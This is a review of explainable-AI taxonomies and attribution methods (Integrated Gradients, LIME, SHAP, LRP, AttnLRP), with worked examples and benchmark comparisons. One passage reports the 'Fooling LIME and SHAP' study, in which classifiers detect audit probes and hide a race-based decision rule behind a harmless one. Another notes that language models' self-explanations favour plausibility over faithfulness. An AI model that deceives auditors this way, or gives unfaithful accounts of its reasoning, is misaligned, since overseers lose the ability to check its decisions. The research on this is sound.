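# Does the classic taxonomy of explanation methods still fit modern AI models?

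## How explanation methods are sorted, and the questions used here

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that tries to show people why an AI model produced an output, or what the model represents internally. An explanation method is a procedure that takes a model, and often one particular input, and returns an account of what the model computed. Because there are so many methods, researchers have written surveys that sort them into taxonomies, which are sets of categories based on stated criteria. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) reviewed more than 50 surveys and found that their taxonomies overlapped considerably but differed in focus.

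The surveys also disagree about where particular methods go. Integrated Gradients scores each pixel or word of an input by averaging derivatives of the model's output along a path from a blank reference input to the real one. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, discuss it under "local perturbations", while McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, class it as gradient-based rather than perturbation-based. DeepLIFT, a related method, compares each neuron's value with its value on a reference input. According to a table in Speith (2022), *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, McDermid and colleagues class DeepLIFT as perturbation-based, and Samek and Müller do not. Both surveys therefore separate the two methods, but in opposite ways, even though McDermid and colleagues report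 that DeepLIFT approximates Integrated Gradients well in most situations.

Part of this inconsistency comes from different definitions. Samek and Müller define their class as methods that analyse the model's response to local changes, and they explicitly include gradients, since a derivative is the response to a very small change. For McDermid and colleagues, a perturbation method has to remove, mask or alter a feature and observe the difference. Each placement of Integrated Gradients is therefore correct under its own definition. The DeepLIFT entry is more doubtful. McDermid and colleagues describe DeepLIFT in the same paragraph as Integrated Gradients, among the variants of gradient-based methods, and do not call it perturbation-based there. The label seems to be Speith's own reading, perhaps because DeepLIFT works from the difference between two inputs. He also lists gradients as a popular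 way of "leveraging structure", a category he takes from Samek and Müller, although they put gradients in a different one. Speith was reviewing inconsistent classification and still seems to have confused the categories, so a newcomer will probably struggle with them too.

### The basic terms, with two models as examples

A model is a function fitted to data. An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each category it knows. Samek and Müller retell the case of one that won PASCAL VOC, a competition in recognising objects in photographs. It recognised horses by a copyright watermark that appeared on many of the horse pictures, and for years neither the organisers nor the participants noticed. A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and it writes by repeating this step.

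An attribution is a score for how much one element contributed to an output. For the horse classifier, this could be one number per pixel, usually drawn as a heatmap over the picture. For a language model, it could be one number per word. Suppose the model continues "The letters from my lawyer" and gives a high probability to "were". An attribution method might give a large score to "letters" and a small one to "lawyer". Samek and Müller mention a test of this sort, in which researchers check whether the highest-scoring word is the grammatical subject, or at least a noun that agrees with the verb in number.

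A neural network computes in layers, and an activation is the vector of numbers it computes at one layer for one input or token. Each entry of that vector belongs to one neuron. Samek (2024), in the summer school lecture *From Feature Attributions to Next-Generation Explainable AI*, shows neuron 256 in layer 18 of a language model. The ten sentences from a set of Wikipedia summaries that activated it most strongly suggest that it responds to transport systems, particularly railways. Ten sentences are weak evidence of what a neuron does in general, and Samek writes only that it "seems to" respond this way.

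*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines an explanation's faithfulness as how accurately it "reflects the true reasoning process of the model", and its plausibility as how convincing it is to humans. A heatmap for the horse classifier that highlights the horse's head would be plausible but unfaithful, because the classifier relies on the watermark. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by comparing a model's highlights with highlights that people made. By that measure, a faithful heatmap that highlights the watermark would score badly. The greater danger is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. A judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful reason for it, may be worse off than a judge who sees no reason at all.

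### What the surveys agree on

Speith reviewed eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that contain or propose a taxonomy. He describes the papers as representative but does not claim that he selected them systematically. He found only three distinctions that recur across them.

The stage distinction separates ante-hoc from post-hoc explanation. Ante-hoc means that developers build a model people can follow from the start, such as a linear regression or a decision tree. Post-hoc methods explain a finished model. The two categories can overlap, because a decision tree with thousands of branches is too large for anyone to follow and may itself need a post-hoc method. McDermid and colleagues also divide explanations by time, but they count from the moment of the prediction (before, during, after). Their "post-hoc" can therefore mean after a patient has received a decision, while in the rest of the literature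 it means after training.

A model-agnostic post-hoc method needs only inputs and outputs, so it works for any type of model, while a model-specific one depends on a particular architecture or on access to the internals. A local explanation concerns one output ("why is this picture a horse?"), and a global one concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. Some surveys add intermediate steps, such as the "cohort" category that Sokol and Flach, one of the teams in Speith's review, put between local and global.

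### Four ways of building a taxonomy

Beyond this common stock the papers part ways, and Speith groups them by what they take as the main principle of division.

Some researchers sort methods by functioning, meaning how a method gets information out of the model. Speith's example is Samek and Müller, whose categories include local perturbations, leveraging structure, and meta-explanations, which Speith describes as working on explanations that other methods have already produced. He thinks this suits people who want to invent new methods. Others, including McDermid and colleagues for the most part, sort by result, with categories for feature importance, surrogate models (simple models that imitate the original) and examples. This suits someone who must choose a method for an application and knows what its users will want to see.

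A larger group classifies methods along several separate dimensions. The core dimensions are stage, access and scope, and a survey can add others, such as output format or type of problem. This approach sets no limit on the number of dimensions, and Sokol and Flach list more than thirty, which is too many to give an overview.

The last approach combines the other three. Its upper levels divide methods into ante-hoc or post-hoc and model-agnostic or model-specific, and the level below has four categories: explanation by simplification, explanation by feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. Speith rightly advises caution with these schemes. Placing the four categories on one level of a tree makes them look mutually exclusive, but "local" and "visual" describe different properties, and a heatmap for one photograph has both. He notes that LIME, a well-known method, plausibly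 belongs in all four categories.

### The table of conflicts

LIME is also among the methods that the surveys label most differently. It samples many variations of one input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model, often a linear one, to the outputs. TCAV measures how strongly a class score depends on a user-defined concept, such as stripes. A counterfactual explanation gives a similar input that would have led to a different output. For instance, it might show what change in a patient's condition would have allowed a discharge from hospital. Speith compares how Angelov and colleagues (2021), Belle and Papantonis (2021) and the two surveys from the opening example classify such methods. The relevant rows of that comparison follow.

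| Method | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | – | feature relevance | feature importance, gradient-based | local perturbations |
| DeepLIFT | – | feature relevance | feature importance, perturbation-based (Speith's reading) | leveraging structure |
| LIME | surrogate model | explanation by simplification | feature importance, perturbation-based | surrogates |
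| TCAV | concept model | – | – | meta-explanation |
| Counterfactual explanations | – | local explanation | example-based | – |

The conflicts are of different kinds. LIME's is mostly harmless, because anyone who knows how the method works can reconcile its labels. "Simplification" and "surrogate" are two names for the same category, and the third label is also correct, since the weights of the fitted linear model serve as feature scores.

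Counterfactual explanations are harder to classify. They can be both "local", which describes scope, and "example-based", which describes the result. But Belle and Papantonis list them as local explanations in their overview and then describe them in their section on simplification, where they fit poorly.

The surveys had no proper place for TCAV. Samek and Müller put it in their last category next to a method that clusters heatmaps, although TCAV does not operate on other explanations. The two methods share only that they go beyond scoring the input of a single prediction. Angelov and colleagues gave TCAV its own category. It is the only method in the table that explains in terms of something other than the model's input features, and it looks like an early sign of the trouble that later methods cause for the taxonomy.

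To fix this, Speith proposes keeping the existing dimensions (stage, access, scope and output format) and adding functioning and result, with room for others such as the type of input data. Many of the dimensions allow a method to have several values at once, so LIME can be both a surrogate and a source of feature scores. He also proposes a searchable database of methods and a decision tree for choosing among them.

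This handles the older disagreements well, but it helps less with TCAV and counterfactuals, which now both fall under "feature relevance". Speith notes this problem and suggests separating them with subcategories by type of feature, since a counterfactual uses features the input already has, while TCAV uses features a person constructed. He also suggests adding a dimension for fidelity, which others call faithfulness. Both suggestions come late in the paper, as possible extensions.

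### Where "first generation" and "next generation" come from

Samek's July 2024 lecture uses the labels that now divide older explanation methods from newer ones. The first part of its syllabus, "First Generation XAI", covers attribution. Later slides use "XAI 1.0" and, for what comes after, "Explainability 2.0: Where, What and How". The argument behind the slogan is that a heatmap shows where the important features are, but not what they are or how the model uses them. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) likewise objects that attribution methods leave people to guess what kind of feature the model detected.

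*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) explains the gap by noting that a heatmap combines many internal processes that act on the same pixels, so their separate contributions are mixed together. Other methods synthesise an image to show what one neuron responds to, but they do not show whether the model used that neuron for a given picture. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) tries to combine the two approaches. In Samek's slides, it first finds the internal concepts that were relevant to a prediction, then makes a separate heatmap for each (where) and collects sample images in which the same concept was relevant (what). For a woodpecker called the Northern Flicker, the result is roughly dotted plumage, a red stripe on the neck or head, and a small black eye.

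Samek had used the label before, in the abstract of a March 2023 talk, *Concept-Level Explainable AI* (Samek, 2023), which calls CRP "a next-generation XAI technique". The notice for another Porto talk, DEI's *Towards Next-Generation Explainable AI*, adds a second method, Prototypical Concept Explanation. It describes both methods as explaining single predictions through concepts people can understand and allowing a systematic look at the model's global behaviour. Samek was still using the label in June 2025, as the title of a half-day course, *Next-Generation Explainable AI* (Samek, 2025).

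All of these uses come from one researcher's talks and courses, which are weak evidence for dividing the field into generations. The boundary between generations is also not fixed. In the abstract of the 2024 lecture, Samek counts the visualisation of individual neurons among the "initial" techniques, although it is already an attempt at the "what". *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) numbers the generations differently. It calls systems that explained themselves by restating hand-coded rules the "first generation" and the systems then in development the third, and asks whether a fourth is coming. So "next-generation" is useful as a loose name for methods that explain through concepts, internal features, generated examples or text, but no argument should depend on it.

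### Three meanings of "generative"

A second label causes more confusion, since people attach "generative" to explanation in three quite different situations.

An older explanation method can be applied to a generative model. For example, someone may want to know which earlier words led a language model to produce the next one. Samek's lecture adapts Layer-wise Relevance Propagation to language models and includes an evaluation on Mixtral 8x7b. This technique passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, and the result is again a set of scores over the input.

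The explainer may also be generative while the model it explains is an ordinary classifier. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes an added component that learns from human-written explanations to write a textual explanation of a model's decision. This training rewards text that resembles what a person would say but does not require it to match what the classifier computed, so it favors plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness.

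A model may also explain itself, without a separate explainer, as when a user asks a language model for an answer and then for its reasons. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train language models favours plausible explanations over faithful ones, and that most evaluations of self-explanations test plausibility.

In practice, these explanations differ in how they can fail. A heatmap for a language model may have the wrong scores. A separate text generator may reproduce patterns from its training data that have nothing to do with the classifier. A self-explanation may reflect the model's computation no more closely than any other text the model generates.

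### Seven questions

This report turns each of Speith's dimensions into a question and allows a method to have more than one answer, because a single tree with one box per method cannot cover all this. Four of the questions are old.

1. At what stage does the method apply: to a finished model, or before or during training?
2. What access does it need? The usual pair, agnostic or specific, is too coarse. Samek and Müller mention SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of an input. It makes no use of the model's internal structure and still needs the gradients, which many commercial services do not provide.
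3. What does it explain? One output or the whole model is the classic choice, but "why a car?" and "why a car and not a truck?" are different questions about the same output. Samek and Müller also point out that a plain gradient explains how the prediction would change, which is not the prediction itself.
4. By what operation does it work: differentiating, perturbing, passing scores backward, fitting a surrogate, searching for an input, or something else?

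When nearly every method scored input features, the surveys could also give little attention to what units an explanation uses, where those units come from, and whether the explainer must be trained. The units were pixels or words taken from the data, and the explainer was a fixed formula that needed no training. Newer methods differ on these three points.

5. In what unit is the explanation? For telling dogs from cats, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) observes, "the shape of whiskers" informs most people better than the relevance of isolated pixels. Sound makes the point more sharply. Samek shows a classifier that tells male from female speakers, where scores over the raw recording can mean little to a person. One of the remedies he lists is to turn the explanation into something audible.
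6. Who supplies the vocabulary, and is the explainer itself a trained model? *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) describes concepts as replacing data features as the "vocabulary" of an explanation, with meanings that a human defines. If people choose the list, the method may miss whatever they did not think to include. If a trained explainer chooses the words, its own training becomes one more thing to examine.
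7. How can anyone check the claim? For heatmaps a common test removes the features with the highest scores first and records how fast the model's output falls. Samek and Müller warn that one can design a method to do well on precisely this test. They also describe toy tasks with a known answer, such as a network that must add two numbers hidden in a sequence of random ones, so that a good explanation has to pick out those two. For most real models no such answer exists. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) states the difficulty for language models: nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions, and their verdicts on faithfulness can vary from task to task and from model to model.

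## Scoring input features by gradients and by perturbation

Most of the methods in Speith's table score the input features of a single prediction. They differ in what access to the model they need, how they work and what their scores explain. Surveys usually sort them by how they work, into gradient methods and perturbation methods. That division is an unreliable guide to their results, as a function with two inputs shows.

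### Five methods on one function

Suppose a sentiment classifier checks a review for two words, "wonderful" and "engaging". The input x₁ is 1 if the first word is present and 0 if it is absent, and x₂ does the same for the second word. Either word alone makes the classifier certain that the review is positive:

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

The review contains both words, so the input is (1, 1) and the output is 1. The baseline input is (0, 0), a review with neither word, and its output is 0. The inputs may also take values in between, as the numbers that represent words in a real network do.

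The plain gradient is the oldest idea here. In a linear model the score of a class is a sum of weights times feature values, so each product is that feature's contribution. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, traces pixel scores back to this simple case. In a neural network the derivative takes the place of the weight:

gradientᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, computed at the input

Many tools multiply the gradient by the feature's value ("input × gradient"), which changes nothing here because both values are 1. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, well above the cap, so a small change in either input leaves the output at 1 and both scores are 0. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat this as a basic defect. Their sensitivity axiom requires a nonzero score for a feature if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and give different outputs.

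Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records the drop in the output:

occlusionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to its baseline value)

Without "wonderful" the input is (0, 1) and the output is still 1, because "engaging" is enough. Removing only "engaging" also leaves the output at 1, so both scores are again 0.

LIME makes its altered copies z of the input by removing features, and gives each copy a weight π(z) that is larger the closer the copy is to the original. Its linear model, g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, is the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

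Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The fitted w₁ and w₂ are the scores. With two features there are only four possible copies. If every missing word multiplies a copy's weight by a factor k, both scores are k/(1 + k). For k = 1, where all copies count equally, that is 0.5 each. As k shrinks, the copies closest to the original dominate the fit and the scores approach 0, as with occlusion. So the explanation depends on k, a setting that many users probably never look at. Sundararajan and colleagues make a similar objection to LIME in general, that its samples are not guaranteed to reach beyond the flat part of the function.

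Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. The calculation starts at the baseline, adds the features one by one in some order, and records how much each one changes the output when it arrives. It then averages over all orders:

Shapleyᵢ = average over all n! orders of [f(features before i, plus i) − f(features before i)]

If "wonderful" is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and "engaging" adds nothing. In the reverse order, "engaging" accounts for the whole increase. Averaged over the two orders, each word scores 0.5.

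SHAP is a family of methods that estimate these values for machine learning models. One of them, KernelSHAP, is a special case of LIME that sets LIME's weights, loss and regularisation so that the fitted coefficients are Shapley values (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024, *AttnLRP*). Estimates are necessary because the exact calculation takes too much computation for most inputs. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and going through them in just one order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

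Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline b to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal α, so their sum is 2α. Each derivative is 1 until α reaches 0.5, where the sum hits the cap, and 0 after that. Its average is 0.5, so each input scores 0.5. Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually come within 5% of it. They recommend checking for completeness, which means that the scores add up to f(x) − f(b), here 1. Shapley values also have this property, but the gradient and occlusion scores add up to 0 here.

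On this function, one gradient method and one perturbation method fail in the same way, while another gradient method and another perturbation method both give scores of 0.5 and 0.5.

### A second function

Now let f = x₁ × x₂², with the same input and baseline. The output is zero if either feature is zero, and the second feature is squared.

The derivatives at (1, 1) are x₂² = 1 and 2x₁x₂ = 2. Removing either feature reduces the output to 0, so occlusion gives 1 and 1. For Shapley values, the feature added second gets all the credit, so each feature averages 1/2 over the two orders. For Integrated Gradients, the derivatives along the line are α² and 2α², and their integrals are 1/3 and 2/3.

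| Method | Access needed | min(1, x₁ + x₂) | x₁ × x₂² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | derivatives | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Occlusion | outputs | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| LIME, equal weights | outputs | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shapley values | outputs | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | derivatives | 0.5, 0.5 | 1/3, 2/3 |

The old division fits the last column better. Up to scale, the gradient agrees with Integrated Gradients, and occlusion agrees with LIME and Shapley values. The distinction between gradients and perturbation therefore reflects a real difference, but it does not predict which methods agree. For the first function, agreement depends on whether a method covers the whole path back to the baseline or makes only one change to the input. For the second, it depends on whether a method uses intermediate feature values. Shapley values treat each feature only as present (1) or absent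 (0), so the square cannot affect them, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1.

Neither answer to the second function is simply wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, the smaller value that sets it, while Shapley values attribute half to each feature. They call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective". They prove that Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that always treats symmetric features equally, but Shapley values average over many paths, so the theorem doesn't cover them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about the later proofs. Several sets of axioms single out the straight-line method, which counts in its favour, but each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

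### Why surveys filed Integrated Gradients both ways

Integrated Gradients computes its scores from derivatives, but the scores divide up f(x) − f(b), the change in output from removing every feature at once. Both placements in the surveys therefore have a basis in the method. The third and fourth of the seven questions (what does the method explain, and by what operation?) separate these two properties, and each question has one clear answer for Integrated Gradients.

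DeepLIFT is a similar hybrid. It passes credit backward through the network, but uses a ratio of two finite changes where the gradient would use a derivative. The first function can be written as a small network, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Between the baseline and the input, the value inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio of the changes is 1/2, so each word gets a score of 0.5, although the derivative at the input is 0.

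Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) also works backward, splitting each neuron's share of the output score among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that one version of LRP and one version of DeepLIFT are the same as input × gradient in ReLU networks with a zero baseline and no bias terms.

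Sundararajan and colleagues propose an axiom, implementation invariance, that divides these methods differently from the usual grouping. It requires two networks that give the same output for every input to get the same attributions. Gradients satisfy it because the chain rule gives the same derivative however the network computes its output. DeepLIFT and LRP use ratios of finite changes, for which the chain rule does not hold, and their paper shows two equivalent networks that get different scores from these methods. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP and SmoothGrad among the methods that satisfy the axiom. This criterion therefore groups SHAP with the gradients and excludes DeepLIFT, which surveys often call a gradient method.

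Whether failing the axiom is a defect depends on what the explanation is for. If the goal is to show how the output depends on the input, the network's internal wiring should not affect the scores. But if a faithful explanation has to reflect the model's reasoning process, two networks that reach the same output by different routes might well need different explanations.

### Removal as a common mechanism

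Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, describe the usual categories as "loose collections of approaches that seldom share a precise mechanism". They precisely define a narrower class, removal-based explanations, which measure what happens when groups of features are missing. Three choices determine each such explanation.

1. How does the method remove a feature? Occlusion sets it to zero. Other methods blur part of the picture or fill the gap with a generative model. KernelSHAP draws replacement values from the data and averages over the results.
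2. Which behaviour of the model does it analyse? This may be one prediction, the error on one prediction, or the error over a whole dataset.
3. How does it summarise the effects? It may remove features one at a time, fit an additive model as LIME does, or compute Shapley values.

The scheme covers 26 existing methods, and Covert and colleagues recombined its choices to build and compare more than 60 new ones. It also makes the difference between local and global methods less fundamental. For example, a permutation test is a global method that shuffles one column of a dataset and measures how much worse the model gets. Like occlusion, it removes one feature at a time, but in the scheme the two differ in how they remove the feature and which behaviour they measure.

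Such a scheme can show why two methods disagree. In the first worked function, occlusion and Shapley values both removed features by setting them to 0, and both analysed the prediction. They differed only in how they summarised the results, which is why occlusion gave scores of 0 and 0 while Shapley values gave 0.5 and 0.5. The scheme can also separate methods that share a name. LIME for images replaces missing parts with default values, while LIME for tables samples replacements from a distribution, so a result about one may not hold for the other.

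Covert and colleagues' framework does not settle where perturbation methods end and gradient methods begin. Like Samek and Müller, they regard a gradient as a very small perturbation, but their definition excludes methods that never remove a whole feature, and the 26 methods in their framework include neither the plain gradient nor Integrated Gradients.

### The tests of 2018 and 2020

The early evidence for these methods was mostly convincing examples. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, and found that it used the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry model, they noticed that atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, and traced this to a flaw in the architecture. These examples are useful, but they do not show how often a heatmap is misleading.

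Adebayo and colleagues tested this in two experiments, reasoning that a heatmap that explains what a model has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In the first, they took trained image classifiers, including Inception v3 on ImageNet photographs and smaller networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They replaced the weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down to the input, and compared the heatmaps at each stage with the original. In the second, they trained new networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared the heatmaps with those of a properly trained network.

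The plain gradient and GradCAM, which computes gradients with respect to the last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed. It differs from the plain gradient only in setting negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU, but its heatmaps did not change in any of the networks when the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that uses neither a model nor training data. The gradient methods therefore got different results on the tests, which the old category gives no reason to expect.

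In heatmaps from Integrated Gradients and input × gradient on Inception v3, the outline of a bird remained recognisable after several of the 17 blocks of layers had random weights. But the signs of the scores changed, and their rank correlation with the original scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input, so the input image stays visible in the heatmap whatever the model does. Someone looking only at the heatmap could mistake it for a legitimate explanation.

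Later work weakened the conclusions about individual methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. When images contain two objects and only one determines the label, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation pass. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that all methods that leave the gradients unmodified react to random weights, and counts DeepLIFT among them. Covert and colleagues, however, cite work that describes DeepLIFT as a modified gradient, so the literature classifies it inconsistently. Passing the check is also weak evidence for a method, since scores that depend on the weights in a meaningless way would change too.

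Perturbation methods such as LIME and SHAP have a different weakness. They explain a model by testing it on altered copies of the input, many of which don't resemble the real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that exploit this. Each classifier detects whether a record is real or an altered copy. It decides real records by a sensitive attribute such as race, and applies a harmless rule based on other features to the copies, so the explanation mostly describes the harmless rule. One of the datasets was COMPAS, which holds records of US defendants and whether they reoffended. There, Slack and colleagues measured the percentage of records for which each feature ranked among the top three. *SHLIME* (2025), a later attempt at a defence, reproduces this measure.

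This attack comes from someone who wants to deceive an auditor, so it is weak evidence of how LIME and SHAP perform on models that weren't built to deceive. But auditors are the people who may need to explain a model without access to its gradients. Covert and colleagues argue for replacing removed features with values drawn from their distribution given the remaining features. This should make the altered copies more realistic and so harder for such a detector to recognize, although the distribution is hard to estimate. Gradient methods can also be manipulated, and Adebayo and colleagues cite two attacks on them.

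*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes both weaknesses in language models. It calls an attribution faithful if the scores predict the effects of a set of interventions (agreement) and if the model's training covered the altered inputs those interventions produce (validity). Gradient methods fail on agreement because they measure the effect of tiny changes, when people want to know the effect of removing whole words. Perturbation methods do remove words, but they fail on validity because the model never learned to handle text with words missing. As a remedy, the paper describes training a model on masked text from the start, which makes the explanation partly ante-hoc.

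### Relevance propagation in transformers

The tests of 2018 used image classifiers of an older design. Current language models are transformers, and LRP shows best what changes, because it needs a rule for every kind of layer. For a linear layer, in which neuron j computes zⱼ as a weighted sum of its inputs xᵢ, the basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wⱼᵢxᵢ / (zⱼ + ε)) × Rⱼ

Here R is relevance, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Ideally, total relevance stays the same from layer to layer (conservation), so each score is a share of the output.

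Transformers use a step called attention to set how much information each token takes from the others. For each token, the model computes a raw score for each of the other tokens, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 with a function called softmax, and uses these weights to average vectors called values. Achtibat and colleagues identify two problems with applying LRP to attention.

Softmax gives each of N inputs a weight of 1/N even when all their raw scores are 0, so part of its output doesn't come from any input. A rule that distributes all the relevance among the inputs can assign some to an input whose value is 0, and the next step backward then divides by that value. In an example with a Wikipedia article on Mount Everest, two of the earlier rules produced positive and negative scores as large as 10¹⁵ in magnitude, and the heatmap looked like random noise.

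The other problem is that attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, a weight a and a value v. Applying the basic rule to each factor while holding the other fixed assigns the full relevance of a × v to a and again to v, so the total relevance doubles instead of being conserved.

An earlier variant, CP-LRP, avoids both problems by treating the attention weights as constants. Relevance then flows only through the values, and the parts of the model that decide where to attend get none. AttnLRP replaces this with new rules. For softmax, with sᵢ as the i-th weight and R′ as the relevance that arrives from above, it uses

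Rᵢ = xᵢ × (R′ᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

An input of 0 now gets a relevance of 0, which removes the explosion. A bias term keeps the relevance that the inputs do not account for. When two values are multiplied, each gets half of the relevance. Layers that only rescale their input to a standard size pass relevance on unchanged, because the basic approach would lose about 99% of it there.

To measure faithfulness, Achtibat and colleagues ran the usual removal test twice, once removing the most relevant input elements first and once the least relevant. The score is the area between the model's two confidence curves, and a larger area is better. The table shows part of the results for an image transformer (ViT-B-16) and for a language model (LLaMa 2-7b) tested on classifying film reviews and predicting the next word of Wikipedia articles. AtMan is a perturbation method that suppresses tokens inside the attention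 step.

| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Input × gradient | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| AtMan | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | – | – |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP leads in every column, but these are its developers' own results. On images, CP-LRP reaches 6.06 once it uses the same noise-reducing rule for linear layers as AttnLRP, so that rule explains most of AttnLRP's gain there. Integrated Gradients ran with 20 steps, the bottom of the range that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, and they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. KernelSHAP required too much computation for the language model, which leaves AtMan as the only perturbation method in the language columns. The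 measure itself removes tokens, so the scores may partly reflect how the model responds to unnatural inputs. AttnLRP's improvement over CP-LRP on language still looks real, because the two methods share most of their rules and the gap is large on both tasks. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early implementations of LRP on transformers left out the feed-forward blocks, so a poor result for "LRP" in an older comparison may come from an incomplete version.

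AttnLRP's clearer advantage over perturbation is that it needs less computation. It takes one backward pass, or two forward passes and one backward pass in a version that saves memory. A perturbation method that removes one token at a time needs a forward pass for each token, so a 1,000-token prompt takes 1,000 passes. However, the perturbation method needs no extra memory and no access to the model's internals.

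The drawback of LRP is that someone has to work out the rules, and Samek, one of the developers of AttnLRP, tells his students that adapting LRP to completely new architectures is challenging. In code, the method can look like a small change to an ordinary gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes it as the input times a modified gradient. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the record of operations that standard software keeps for computing gradients, and uses the label "model-agnostic" in its title. The label here means only that the method works for many architectures. Unlike the methods that the surveys call model-agnostic, it still requires the whole network.

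### Recent comparisons on language models

The classic methods are still the standard baselines for new ones. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares its own method with input × gradient, LIME, occlusion, a gradient version of SHAP and a newer method called ReAgent. The comparison covers six language models and four measures of faithfulness, but only seven prompts.

*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers. It tested them on DistilBERT, a small transformer that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Integrated Gradients gave the most stable scores and highlighted words such as "wonderful", KernelSHAP varied with its settings, and attention rollout often highlighted punctuation. This is weak evidence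 because the assessment was qualitative and judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted words plausibly influence the prediction, which is closer to a test of plausibility.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP, a perturbation method, with Integrated Gradients, a gradient method, using 116 internal features of a language model as inputs instead of words. The two methods give the same result for a linear model, as expected from their formulas, and almost the same result for a small neural network. The correlation between importance scores and the measured effects of changing the features was 0.279 for SHAP and 0.278 for Integrated Gradients, so the methods agree with each other far better than either agrees with the measured effects. Neither reliably predicted the direction of the effect.

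Other pairs of methods can disagree. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) is about a gap between LRP and leave-one-out, which is occlusion of a single feature. Given the two worked functions, this gap should not be surprising, and it does not by itself show which method is wrong.

### Attributing a long answer

All the formulas so far explain a single number. A classifier provides one, but a language model that writes 300 tokens makes 300 predictions. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each prediction as a separate classification, so any classic method can explain one step. This would produce 300 heatmaps, and the later ones would partly cover text that the model wrote itself.

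The usual solution is to add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to each token of its answer. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) takes this sum as the quantity to explain, and any gradient or perturbation method can then distribute it over the prompt. The paper leaves out punctuation and formatting marks to reduce noise. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which uses second derivatives as well as first ones, explains the same sum for a chosen stretch of the answer, and the computation it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens to explain. On Phi-3 14B with contexts of 1,024 tokens, the full method took 520 seconds for 1,000 examples and used 47 GB of memory. An approximation took 375 seconds and used 39 GB, and it scored only slightly lower on a token-removal test (0.58 versus 0.60).

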